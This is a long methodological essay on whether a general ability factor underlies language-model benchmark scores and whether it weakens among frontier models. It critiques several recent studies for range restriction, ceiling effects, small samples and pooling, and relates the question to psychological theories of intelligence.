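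Families of related models cause a similar problem. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs may end up with a weaker version of the same profile, for example scores of 40, 30 and 45 where the larger model has 80, 60 and 90. The two models look like evidence that abilities rise together, although the smaller model's profile is largely a copy of the larger one's. Models from separate companies can also resemble one another because they trained on the same data.

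A shared fault in the testing software is harder to notice. If the software loses a fifth of a model's answers because it can't read their format, scores of 80, 60 and 70 on three benchmarks become 64, 48 and 56, and the model looks worse at everything. Running every model through one system, as the leaderboard behind Zhu's data does, makes the scores comparable, but a fault in that system can affect all the benchmarks together.

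Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated the human equivalent. They gave 10,000 simulated people scores on 15 tests, then multiplied all of a person's scores by the same number between 0 and 1 to represent a disturbance such as low motivation, illness or trouble with the language. They grouped people by their score on one test and calculated the first-component share for the other 14. The share was higher among low scorers only when the disturbance was applied, because people with a large disturbance had all their scores lowered together and ended up in the low groups.

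For language models, a software fault can make the general factor look too strong across the whole table and also make it appear to weaken at the top. A strong model with a formatting problem would fall into the weak group and raise the correlations there.

### Comparing slopes instead of correlations

In the range restriction example, the correlations fell, but each test score still rose by 0.89 for every unit of g. This slope is the unstandardised loading, measured on a scale that stays the same for both groups. The standardised loading rescales the slope using the spreads of g and the test scores within each group, so it falls from 0.89 to 0.71. If the unstandardised loadings are equal and only the variance of the factor differs, the tests still depend on general ability in the same way.

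To compare the slopes, the analyst fits the same factor model to both groups at once and checks whether forcing the loadings to be equal makes the fit clearly worse. Reynolds and Keith (2007) did this for 6- to 18-year-olds and found that the unstandardised loadings were equal in the low and high groups, while the variance of g was smaller in the high group.

Reynolds, Keith and Beretvas (2010), in *Use of factor mixture modeling to capture Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, then removed the need to choose a cutoff. Their model assumes several overlapping groups and uses the data to estimate each group's averages and variances and each person's probability of belonging to it. They fitted it separately to two random halves of their sample. Groups with a higher average g again had less variance in g.

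Reynolds and colleagues count this as support for Spearman's law, because the general factor explains less of the variation among the more able. But the same pattern appeared in the range restriction example, where nothing about the tests had changed. Which description is better depends on the question. For predicting a frontier model's coding score from its mathematics score, the low correlation matters whatever its cause. If the question is whether general ability still helps with coding, equal slopes are evidence that it does.

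Reynolds and colleagues also warn that dividing people by observed scores can distort the factor structure and that range restriction can hide a real effect. Splitting a sample in half narrows the range of scores in each group, which makes a true difference between the groups harder to detect.

### A squared term, and how a ceiling imitates one

The nonlinear factor model that Tucker-Drob used avoids dividing people into groups. Without its terms for age, the equation for each test is

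score = a + λ₁g + λ₂g² + u

where a is a constant and λ₂ measures the curve. The slope at any level of g is λ₁ + 2λ₂g. If λ₂ is negative, each further unit of general ability adds less to the score, as Spearman's law predicts.

In Tucker-Drob's estimates for adults, λ₁ was 25.4 and λ₂ was −7.8 for verbal knowledge. An extra standard deviation of g was therefore worth about 41 points at one standard deviation below the average and about 10 points at one standard deviation above it. The squared term was negative for all seven abilities in all three groups, but it was statistically significant for only four abilities in schoolchildren, two in college students and five in other adults. Between the 7th and 93rd percentiles of g, the proportion of variance that g explained fell by roughly 20 to 45 percentage points.

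A test with too many easy questions can produce the same curve. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question depends only on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty. On the scale that Tucker-Drob used, a gap of 0 gives a 50% chance and a gap of 10 gives 75%. Each further 10 points triples the odds of a right answer. Five models evenly spaced in ability would get these scores:

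| Ability | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test (difficulty 0) | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Hard test (difficulty 40) | 1.2% | 3.6% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Let g be 0 for the middle model and rise by 1 for every 10 points of ability. The best-fitting curve for the easy test is about 89.7 + 11.9g − 3.8g². The squared term is clearly negative, although ability affects the odds of a right answer equally at every level. For the hard test, the curve is 10.3 + 11.9g + 3.8g². The same five models would therefore seem to follow Spearman's law on the easy test and its reverse on the hard test.

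Reynolds (2013), in *Interpreting the g Loadings of Intelligence Test Composite Scores*, fitted curved and straight models to five composite scores from a children's intelligence test, in four age groups from 5 to 17. The curved models fitted better, and loadings on g fell as g rose for every composite except nonverbal reasoning, whose squared term was not statistically significant.

These results could mean that general ability matters less and less for verbal, spatial, memory and speed tests but continues to matter for reasoning. They could also occur if the first four tests had too few hard questions for the most able children and the reasoning test had enough. We can't tell from the fitted curves which explanation is right. The same problem would arise with language models if older benchmarks showed a negative squared term at the frontier and newer ones did not.

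The effect of a ceiling also depends on the method. Murray and colleagues found that when scores bunched towards the top, splitting the sample produced the reverse of Spearman's law. Sorjonen and Melin report that the same study found curved loadings in test batteries with such scores. Agreement between the two methods is therefore more convincing than either result alone, but it is not proof. In Sorjonen and Melin's simulations, a disturbance common to all tests also produced a spurious negative curve in 81% to 97% of runs, compared with about 1% without it.

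### Putting easy and hard questions on one scale

Fogarty and Stankov dealt with ceilings by giving able people harder tasks. Matching difficulty to ability gives every group questions that some members pass and others fail. But if weak models take easy questions and strong models take hard ones, a change in the correlations could come from the difference in tests.

Item response models deal with this by jointly estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on a common scale. The table above follows the simplest one, the Rasch model. Two language models that answered different questions can have comparable ability estimates, as long as enough questions overlap. Tucker-Drob simulated some tests with mostly easy questions and others with mostly hard ones. He found that total scores had a curved relationship with true ability, as in the table, while the relationship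 for Rasch estimates was close to a straight line. His own data used this kind of scale, and he found no bunching of scores at either end, which makes his negative squared terms more credible than curves fitted to raw percentages.

If every frontier model answers every question correctly, the method can't show how far their abilities exceed the difficulty of the hardest question. The estimates also depend on which models were tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and cautions that larger frontier models might change which questions are difficult and which ones separate strong models from weak ones. Analysts who study the frontier would have to check the difficulty estimates on frontier models, and there are few of them.

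Another approach rates what each task demands and measures a model by the level of demand it can handle. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* did this for 18 kinds of demand. Average scores on 20 benchmarks levelled off for the most powerful models, while the ability scales still showed clear differences between them. In both model families it examined, moving from the second-largest model to the largest brought smaller gains on nearly every scale. This finding is about how much ability grows with size and is not evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

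### What a convincing frontier test would need

- **The same benchmarks for both groups**, with enough easy and hard questions to separate the models in each, and results for individual questions so that analysts can check for ceilings and floors.
- **One row per model**, run at a common, published budget, with close relatives removed or grouped together. Someone should also read a sample of failed answers to find software faults.
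- **Groups chosen by something outside the battery**, and released over similar lengths of time, so that the trend towards better scores on everything does not inflate the correlations in only one of them.
- **Slopes and spreads as well as correlations.** A real weakening should remain after allowing for range restriction and measurement error, and it should appear both in a comparison of groups and in a model with a squared term.
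- **Enough independent models.** For a single pair of benchmarks, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 takes about 55 models in each group. Some of Krakauer's estimates rest on eight or nine.

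## Does the factor weaken among the newest and strongest models?

The strongest models are usually also the newest, but weakening over time and weakening with ability need different tests. Analysts can test the first by comparing models from different release periods, and the second by comparing strong models with weak ones, preferably released around the same time. The claim that the factor is weakening comes mainly from Krakauer, who compared release periods.

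### Four periods of language models

The 39 models Krakauer studied came out between February 2019 and December 2025, and more than half of the scores in their table are missing. Only 22 had scores on all four benchmarks used in the main comparison over time: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Krakauer divided them into four periods according to the main way developers were improving their models.

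| Period | Main source of improvement | Models | Average correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Larger models, early training on human feedback | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | Competition between many companies, more varied designs | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

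With a fifth benchmark added, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, only the two middle periods had enough models to compare, with seven in each. Between the earlier and later of these periods, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, and effective dimensionality rose from 1.19 to 1.62.

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In the second period, companies all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models differed mainly in how far they had scaled up. Later, companies began to specialise in reasoning, coding or tool use, and a model's score on one benchmark became less predictive of its scores on the others.

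### What can seven or eight models show?

With eight models, a correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.96. The difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant (p = 0.42). Averaging over six pairs of benchmarks is only somewhat more precise than using a single pair, because the same few models supply all six correlations. A study would need about 56 models in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 in one pair.

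The first and last periods have too few models to use. With three models, two components always explain all the variance in scores, however many benchmarks there are. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would still explain on average about 72% of the variance with three models and about 60% with four. The observed shares were 79% and 64%.

Krakauer also reports second eigenvalues of 1.24 for the first period and 1.88 for the last, both above the Kaiser threshold of 1. Neither can be correct. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, and a share of 64% accounts for 2.56 of that, which leaves 1.44 for all the others. The figures appear to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, because Krakauer standardised the scores with a different formula for the standard deviation. The corrected values are about 0.83 and 1.41, so only the last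 period's is above the threshold. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor in that period.

Parallel analysis kept only the first component in every group large enough to test. On five benchmarks, the second eigenvalue rose from 0.22 in the second period to 0.56 in the third, but the threshold for keeping a second component was about 1.8, so high that the test could miss a real second dimension.

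Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the components each time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024, ended at 93.3%, and never fell below 90%. A test for a change in the series put the turning point in early 2024 (p = 0.004). But each value uses the same models as the one before it plus one more, and Krakauer warns that the test can't distinguish a change in structure from an ordinary trend.

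The pooled series is a poor test of weakening because it mixes old and new models. Krakauer says effective dimensionality rises from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five-benchmark version, but the eigenvalues given for all 19 models produce a value of 1.23, so the rise does not appear in the pooled data.

### A shorter period with higher scores

Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain the fall from 92% to 77%, since the models in each period came out within a few months of each other. This is true of the third period, which lasted six months, but the second lasted thirteen. Krakauer estimates that scores rose by between 9 points a year (on MMLU) and 34 (on MATH). General progress therefore had about twice as long to spread out the models' scores in the second period, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

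A narrower range of ability in the third period could explain the whole fall in the correlation. If one factor explains the correlation of 0.90 in the second period, the range-restriction formula gives 0.73 when that factor's variance drops to 30% of its earlier value, which makes its standard deviation a little over half as large. The second period's range was certainly wide, since it includes Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58 on a scale where the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest 100.

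Saturation probably contributed too. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, and the curve fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%.

In a second argument, Krakauer adjusted for release date, which explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in each benchmark. After the adjustment, the first component's share of variance fell from 90% to 77% for all 19 models, and from 93% to 81% on the four-benchmark battery. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, from 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 between GSM8K and HumanEval.

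A shared trend accounts for nearly all of this drop. The 90% share corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.875. If date explains 60% of the variance in every benchmark, adjusting for date should lower that correlation to (0.875 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or about 0.69, which is close to the 0.71 Krakauer found.

The 77% share for the 19 models matches the share in the third period, and Krakauer concludes from this that the field as a whole is now at this lower level. But the 19 models include all seven from the second period, where the share was 92%, so their combined share can't describe the current models, and the match could easily be a coincidence. Zhu's snapshot has the same limitation because it also pools models of different ages.

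I would not treat the 15-point fall as evidence of no change either.

Companies may well have begun to specialise in 2024, but we can't distinguish the effect of specialisation from that of a narrower range of ability using fourteen models from periods of different lengths.

### Two clusters and a rotation of six degrees

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The correlations between these two clusters were negative, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer interprets the clusters as reasoning and execution, and the negative correlations as trade-offs in which gaining one ability weakens another.

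However, the method itself makes the average residual correlation negative. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight on the first component, so removing that component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders for a model then add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, regardless of the models. In the original scores, models that were better at GSM8K were also better at GPQA Diamond.

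The grouping of the benchmarks is more informative, but difficulty could explain it just as well as reasoning could. MATH and GPQA Diamond are hard, while GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, and the best models approached full marks on them sooner. This difference can create a second dimension even if all four benchmarks measure a single ability.

The clusters were only partly stable over time. Between the second and third periods, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed (−0.74 to −0.77). Krakauer interprets the first change as a sign of specialisation, but each correlation is based on seven models.

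The factor can also weight the benchmarks differently without becoming weaker. The angle between the first eigenvectors before and after adding a model measures this change. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark analysis turned the eigenvector by 6.4 degrees. In the four-benchmark analysis, no model turned it by more than 0.57 degrees.

Krakauer calls this 6.4-degree turn "the great rotation" and attributes it to models handing routine work over to tools. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights are almost identical. In a check that left out one model at a time, removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the eigenvector by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees across all the models. One unusual model can therefore explain the rotation, without any general change in what the factor measures.

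Krakauer also notes that HumanEval's weight dropped to 0.20. That figure comes from nine models tested on six benchmarks, so the drop reflects a change of tests as well as any change in the models.

### Newer batteries give shares from 25% to 95%

The next three studies, all from 2026, include much newer models but don't compare them with older ones. Comparing their results with those of earlier studies can't show that the factor has weakened either, because the methods differ too much.

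*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing software or using websites. It sorted the benchmarks into five groups, including programming and office work, and estimated each model's ability in each group. Across 55 models, the first component explained 54.8% of the variance in these estimates. When the paper instead ranked the models on each benchmark separately, the first component explained only 25.0% to 33.5%, depending on how many models needed results on a benchmark for it to be included.

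These low shares are partly due to missing scores, which Krsteski and colleagues replaced with the average for the benchmark or group. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 but each has scores for a random half of the models, only a quarter of the models have both scores. Filling the gaps with averages then lowers the correlation to 0.45. The real gaps were often much larger. In the biggest table, with 169 models and 28 benchmarks, a benchmark needed scores from only five models to be included.

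The same data also support a strong common dimension. Krsteski and colleagues gave each model a single ability score, and the resulting ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with the ranking in Epoch AI's capability index. Agent benchmarks may still have less in common with one another than question-and-answer benchmarks do, but the 25% figure can't show how much less.

At the other extreme, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found a first-component share of 95.25%. They describe a table with tasks as rows and models as columns, and they standardised the columns. If they ran the analysis on that table as described, they correlated models across tasks instead of tasks across models. The 95% would then mean that the same tasks were easy or hard for all the models, which could be true even without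 a general factor.

Their other results fit this explanation. Model rankings were only weakly correlated between two tests of rating software vulnerabilities (Kendall's tau of 0.29) and between two tests of identifying attackers (0.24). If the 23 tasks shared 95% of their variance across models, two tasks on the same subject should rank the models almost identically.

Some of that disagreement comes from the testing software. One model, Qwen3.6, scored 0% on a benchmark because the software stopped reading at the first line break, and 85.9% once Berriche and colleagues fixed this. After they standardised the test settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Faults like these can weaken correlations between benchmarks when they affect only some of the scores. Studies that collect published scores, such as Krakauer's, are especially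 exposed to them.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford course project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, examined the structure within a single hard benchmark. The benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, has expert-level questions in many subjects. They analysed 29 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7, on 428 of its text-only multiple-choice questions. They reported an omega hierarchical of 0.998 and concluded that the exam measures one general reasoning factor.

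We can learn very little from that number. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from a statistical model with only one factor, which could not detect any group factors. And with 428 questions, even weak loadings of 0.3 on a single factor would give 0.98.

Their better evidence comes from two results that don't depend on omega. After they removed the general factor, questions from the same subject had about the same average residual correlation as questions from different subjects (−0.462 and −0.466). Models' ability estimates in the four largest subjects also correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with their overall estimates, although the overall estimates include those same questions.

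The project provides little evidence about the frontier. The exam measured ability most precisely among models of middling ability and much less precisely among the strongest. Sharma and colleagues also had to leave out eight models with too many missing answers, and these were disproportionately reasoning models.

### Stronger models on the same leaderboard

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) compared models by ability instead of release date, calculating effective dimensionality for all the models on a leaderboard and again for the top half by average score. Hernández-Orallo made a similar comparison of video game programs and found no sign of diminishing returns, but language models have a much stronger general factor to begin with.

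| Battery | Benchmarks | Models | All models | Top half | Top half expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Both versions of that leaderboard | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

Effective dimensionality rose in all three batteries, as it would if the factor explained less among stronger models. The last column shows how far selection alone would raise it, with no change in how the tests depend on general ability. This calculation assumes normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Two of the observed values are below the expected ones, and the third is slightly above the expected 4.5, which is within its 95% interval of 4.15 to 5.20.

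A stricter selection gives a similar result. In Wang's data on 4,576 models from the second version of the leaderboard, effective dimensionality was 1.78 for all models and 3.94 for the top tenth by average score. Selection alone would raise it to about 5.1. Correlations are therefore weaker among the stronger models, but no weaker than selection would make them. Comparing the top half with the bottom half would be a fairer test, because selection narrows the range of scores in both.

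The weaker correlations still matter when choosing between good models. Wang randomly split the twelve benchmarks into two sets of six 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the best model on one set was not the best on the other.

Wang calls the top half of a leaderboard the frontier, but the top half of a large leaderboard includes many models much weaker than the best few, and the Open LLM Leaderboard lists only open models. In a separate Epoch AI dataset of 49 frontier models and 31 varied benchmarks, effective dimensionality was lower for the top half (5.71) than for all the models (7.12), the opposite of the pattern on the leaderboards.

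Part of this fall comes from having fewer models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives a formula for the effective dimensionality of unrelated scores, TN / (T + N), where T is the number of tests and N the number of models. With 31 tests, it gives about 19 for 49 models and about 14 for 25, so the smaller group would have a lower value even if nothing else differed. The result doesn't show that the factor is stronger among the best models, nor does it support the idea that the factor is weaker.

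Sha and Zhao also show how much a correlation can depend on the choice of models. MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models do better on both tests, which hides the negative relation within the selected group. Other pairs were much more stable. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups they examined.

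### Base models whose scores move closer together

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports that the factor strengthens. The study covers 63 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 16 families. Effective dimensionality on five benchmarks was 1.38 in a group of 26 models, 1.22 in a group of 27, and 1.15 in a group of 3 that Amin labels the frontier. Amin describes this as capabilities locking together as models grow.

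Amin sorted models into the first two groups by how TruthfulQA scores changed when HellaSwag scores rose from one model size to the next, so the groups are not simply small, medium and large models. TruthfulQA scores fell in the first group and rose in the second. Seven models with almost no change belong to neither group. The analysis is partly circular because it sorts models by how two of the benchmarks move together and then measures how closely all five move together.

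The change also comes mostly from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. In the Pythia family, whose eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag correlated at −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was above 0.78. HellaSwag correlated positively with the other three benchmarks at nearly every size. Because TruthfulQA penalises common misconceptions, small models may do worse on it as they learn more of what people commonly write.

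The third group has only three models, too few to show whether the trend continues. With three models, effective dimensionality can't exceed 2, and it would average about 1.7 even if the five benchmarks were unrelated. The drop from 1.38 to 1.22 is based on enough models to take more seriously, but those are fairly small base models, and the drop is evidence about size, not release date. Amin's result gives reason to doubt that the factor always weakens as models improve, but it doesn't show what happens among the most capable ones.

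### Coding and science scores at the frontier

A companion paper, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), examines commercial systems. It covers 34 entries from ten companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026, with scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The two scores correlated at 0.72, or at 0.65 in a core set of 23 models with better-checked scores. Among nine models that also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the first component explained 82% of the variance across the three benchmarks.

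Amin found even higher correlations, above 0.87, within companies that had at least four models. But release date inflates both these figures and the 0.72, because the panel covers almost two years.

Amin's main warning is that leaderboards are ceasing to separate the best models. Amin puts the spread among the top five coding models at 1.3 points on SWE-bench, 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 26.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Amin recommends moving to a new benchmark when the spread on the old one falls below a fifth of the spread on the new one. The spread on SWE-bench is already only 0.14 times the spread on GPQA Diamond.

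Amin states that the correlation stays above 0.5 in every subset tested, but none of those subsets isolates the strongest models. In the paper's full list of scores, the correlation among the 17 entries with the highest SWE-bench scores is only 0.21, with a 95% interval of about −0.30 to 0.63. Adding the next entry, Claude Haiku 4.5, raises it to 0.44. Leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a high coding score and an unusually low science score, raises it to 0.48.

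Range restriction would produce a fall at least this large. The standard deviation of SWE-bench scores is about 17 points in the whole panel and 2 points in the top half. If the relation between coding and science scores stayed the same, this difference alone would lower the correlation from 0.72 to about 0.13. The slope also barely changes, from 0.51 GPQA Diamond points per SWE-bench point in the whole panel to 0.53 in the top half, although the second slope is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 entries.

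Effort settings add to the scatter. GPT-5.4 appears twice in the list. Its SWE-bench score is 77.2 both times, but its GPQA Diamond score is 84.2 at the standard setting and 92.0 at the highest. That difference is almost as large as the spread among the top five.

Adding five models released after Amin fixed the dataset raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75. All five fell within Amin's predicted range, but that range extended 16 points in each direction. Amin also predicts that the correlation will stay above 0.5 until May 2027 in any panel of more than 30 frontier models. A panel that again covers two years of releases could easily stay above 0.5 even if coding scores barely predicted science scores among its best models.

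## Is there one underlying ability, or are many abilities improved at once?

Amin's forecast that coding and science scores will keep correlating assumes that whatever causes the correlation now will last. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for similar correlations among people's test scores. All of them can account for a strong general factor, but only one involves a single underlying ability.

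### Four explanations of why tests correlate

The oldest explanation is that the abilities share a common cause. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy that powers every intellectual task. Later researchers proposed causes that are easier to measure, such as processing speed, working memory or brain size. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reviewed these candidates and found that researchers do not generally accept any of them as the single cause. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) notes that the condition of the brain's white matter, a promising candidate, explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor.

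In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a common cause. He supposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If two tests each use six equally important processes and share three of them, their correlation is 3/6, or 0.5.

When tests sample the processes at random, their correlations look just like those Spearman's general factor would produce. A test that uses 81% of all the processes and one that uses 64% correlate at about 0.72 on average, the same correlation as between two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a general factor. Kovacs and Conway quote a mathematical study that compared the two theories and concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two."

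Critics of Thomson therefore rely on other evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should sample few processes. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate more strongly than similar ones do. Brain damage sometimes impairs only one ability, although the harm should spread if abilities draw on overlapping samples of processes.

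Kovacs and Conway also cite brain damage as evidence against a common ability. An injury can destroy someone's vocabulary but leave intact their ability to rotate shapes in their mind, which they argue could not happen if both skills used the same general ability. They add that scores on tests of reasoning about new problems have risen by up to 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Supporters of a common ability can reply that these injuries and gains affect narrower abilities below the general one.

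Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities help one another grow, which they call mutualism. A child with better short-term memory learns better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their model, each ability grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the ability's current level, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

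xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An ability's final level is therefore its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were unrelated to one another, and every M was 0.05. The abilities grew to an average of about 12 and correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted the results well. Yet two simulated people could have the same overall score, one because of high limits for memory and the other because of high limits for language.

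Small changes in the amount of help have large effects on the correlation. The second formula gives a correlation of 0.51 when M is 0.05 and 0.87 when M is 0.06. Uneven help also produces group factors. When van der Maas and colleagues set M to 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between them, the data had four group factors as well as a general one.

Kovacs and Conway's own explanation is process overlap theory. They argue that tests of all kinds need executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Verbal or spatial processes matter only for tests with that kind of content. Burgoyne (2022) explains that this accounts for both the positive correlations among all tests and the stronger ones among similar tests.

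The executive processes act as a bottleneck, like the central processes in Detterman and Daniel's account. Suppose a question requires an executive step and a verbal step, and someone completes the first 50% of the time and the second 90%. If the steps are independent, they get 45% of such questions right. Raising the executive rate to 98% brings the score to 88%, and most further gains must then come from verbal skill. In a conference summary, Kovacs and Conway report that a general factor fit data simulated from their theory, even though the simulation contained no single general ability.

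| Explanation | What researchers say about people | What it could mean for stronger models (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Spearman expected a weaker factor at higher ability. In van der Maas's simulation of a common cause, the factor only strengthens as people develop. | The factor lasts as long as models differ in the common ability. Improving that ability raises every score. |
| Overlapping samples | The factor may weaken as children acquire specialised processes for different tasks. | The factor weakens if stronger models use specialised processes, and strengthens if they reuse the same ones. |
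| Mutualism | The factor strengthens and then weakens during development, or stays stable if abilities help each other more. | The factor can move in either direction, depending on how much learning one skill helps with others. |
| Process overlap | The factor is stronger in groups of lower ability. | The factor weakens once executive processes are reliable enough for the tests, but not on tests that still strain them. |

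None of these theories was about language models, so the last column is only an extrapolation. A weaker factor at the frontier would fit all four explanations. In the sampling example, if each test also drew on three specialised processes of its own, the tests would share three of nine processes and their correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. But a common cause that varied less among the models could produce the same fall.

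### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses the same problem for language models. Greg Burnham wrote it after Google released Gemini 3, using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. That number predicts scores on individual benchmarks well.

To look for further dimensions, Burnham kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, Burnham used the best score on each benchmark. Many scores were still missing, so Burnham converted the known ones to logits and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

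The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced math problems. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest looked like noise.

The second component had large positive weights for operating a computer, doing office work in a simulated company and building factories in a video game. It had negative weights for two vision benchmarks and the hardest FrontierMath tier. Burnham first interpreted it as skill at agent tasks and weakness in vision and mathematics, but a colleague recognised the pattern as typical of Claude models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest all came from OpenAI and included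 both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component separates companies more than levels of ability.

The method for filling in missing scores may have exaggerated this pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its filled-in scores will reflect the strengths of the whole family. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second dimension, Krakauer's two clusters and Zhu's economic benchmarks are similarly hard to interpret.

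### A deep ability or many separate improvements?

Burnham describes two worlds that could explain the large first component. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

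Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Scores in the contingent world can also have a common cause, the developer's budget rather than an ability inside the model. Suppose differences in total spending shift all of a model's scores together, with a variance of 4, and differences in priorities add an independent variance of 1 to each score. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 4/(4+1), or 0.8. A deep ability with a variance of 4 would produce the same correlation if each test also had an independent variance of 1.

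If the leading companies' budgets became more alike, so that the first variance fell from 4 to 1, the correlation would drop to 0.5. The general factor would weaken at the frontier even though each dollar spent on coding or mathematics produced as much progress as before.

Burnham finds support for both possibilities in the history of AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict loosely filtered web text and beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

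Burnham sees the second component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. But developers might buy this data even if training on it also helped with other tasks. A strong common ability can also coexist with modest differences between companies, so the second component is evidence against only the purest version of the deep world.

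### Does training in one domain help in others?

If a developer works on only one ability, the others should also improve in the deep world, where one underlying ability drives them all. In the contingent world, where abilities rise together only because developers work on many at once, the others should stay the same or even get worse.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes close to testing this. The researchers ranked a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained a simple classifier to recognise the top 10%. They then used the classifier to choose pretraining text from a much larger collection.

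Models trained on text that matched a standard set of benchmarks did best on those benchmarks, but their broader capabilities suffered. When researchers matched the text to 39 varied benchmarks instead, the models also improved on tests that had not been targeted. The losses from narrow targeting are hard to explain if a single ability determines performance on every test. The gains from broad targeting are consistent with a shared ability, but they could also occur because some of the 39 benchmarks resembled the untargeted tests.

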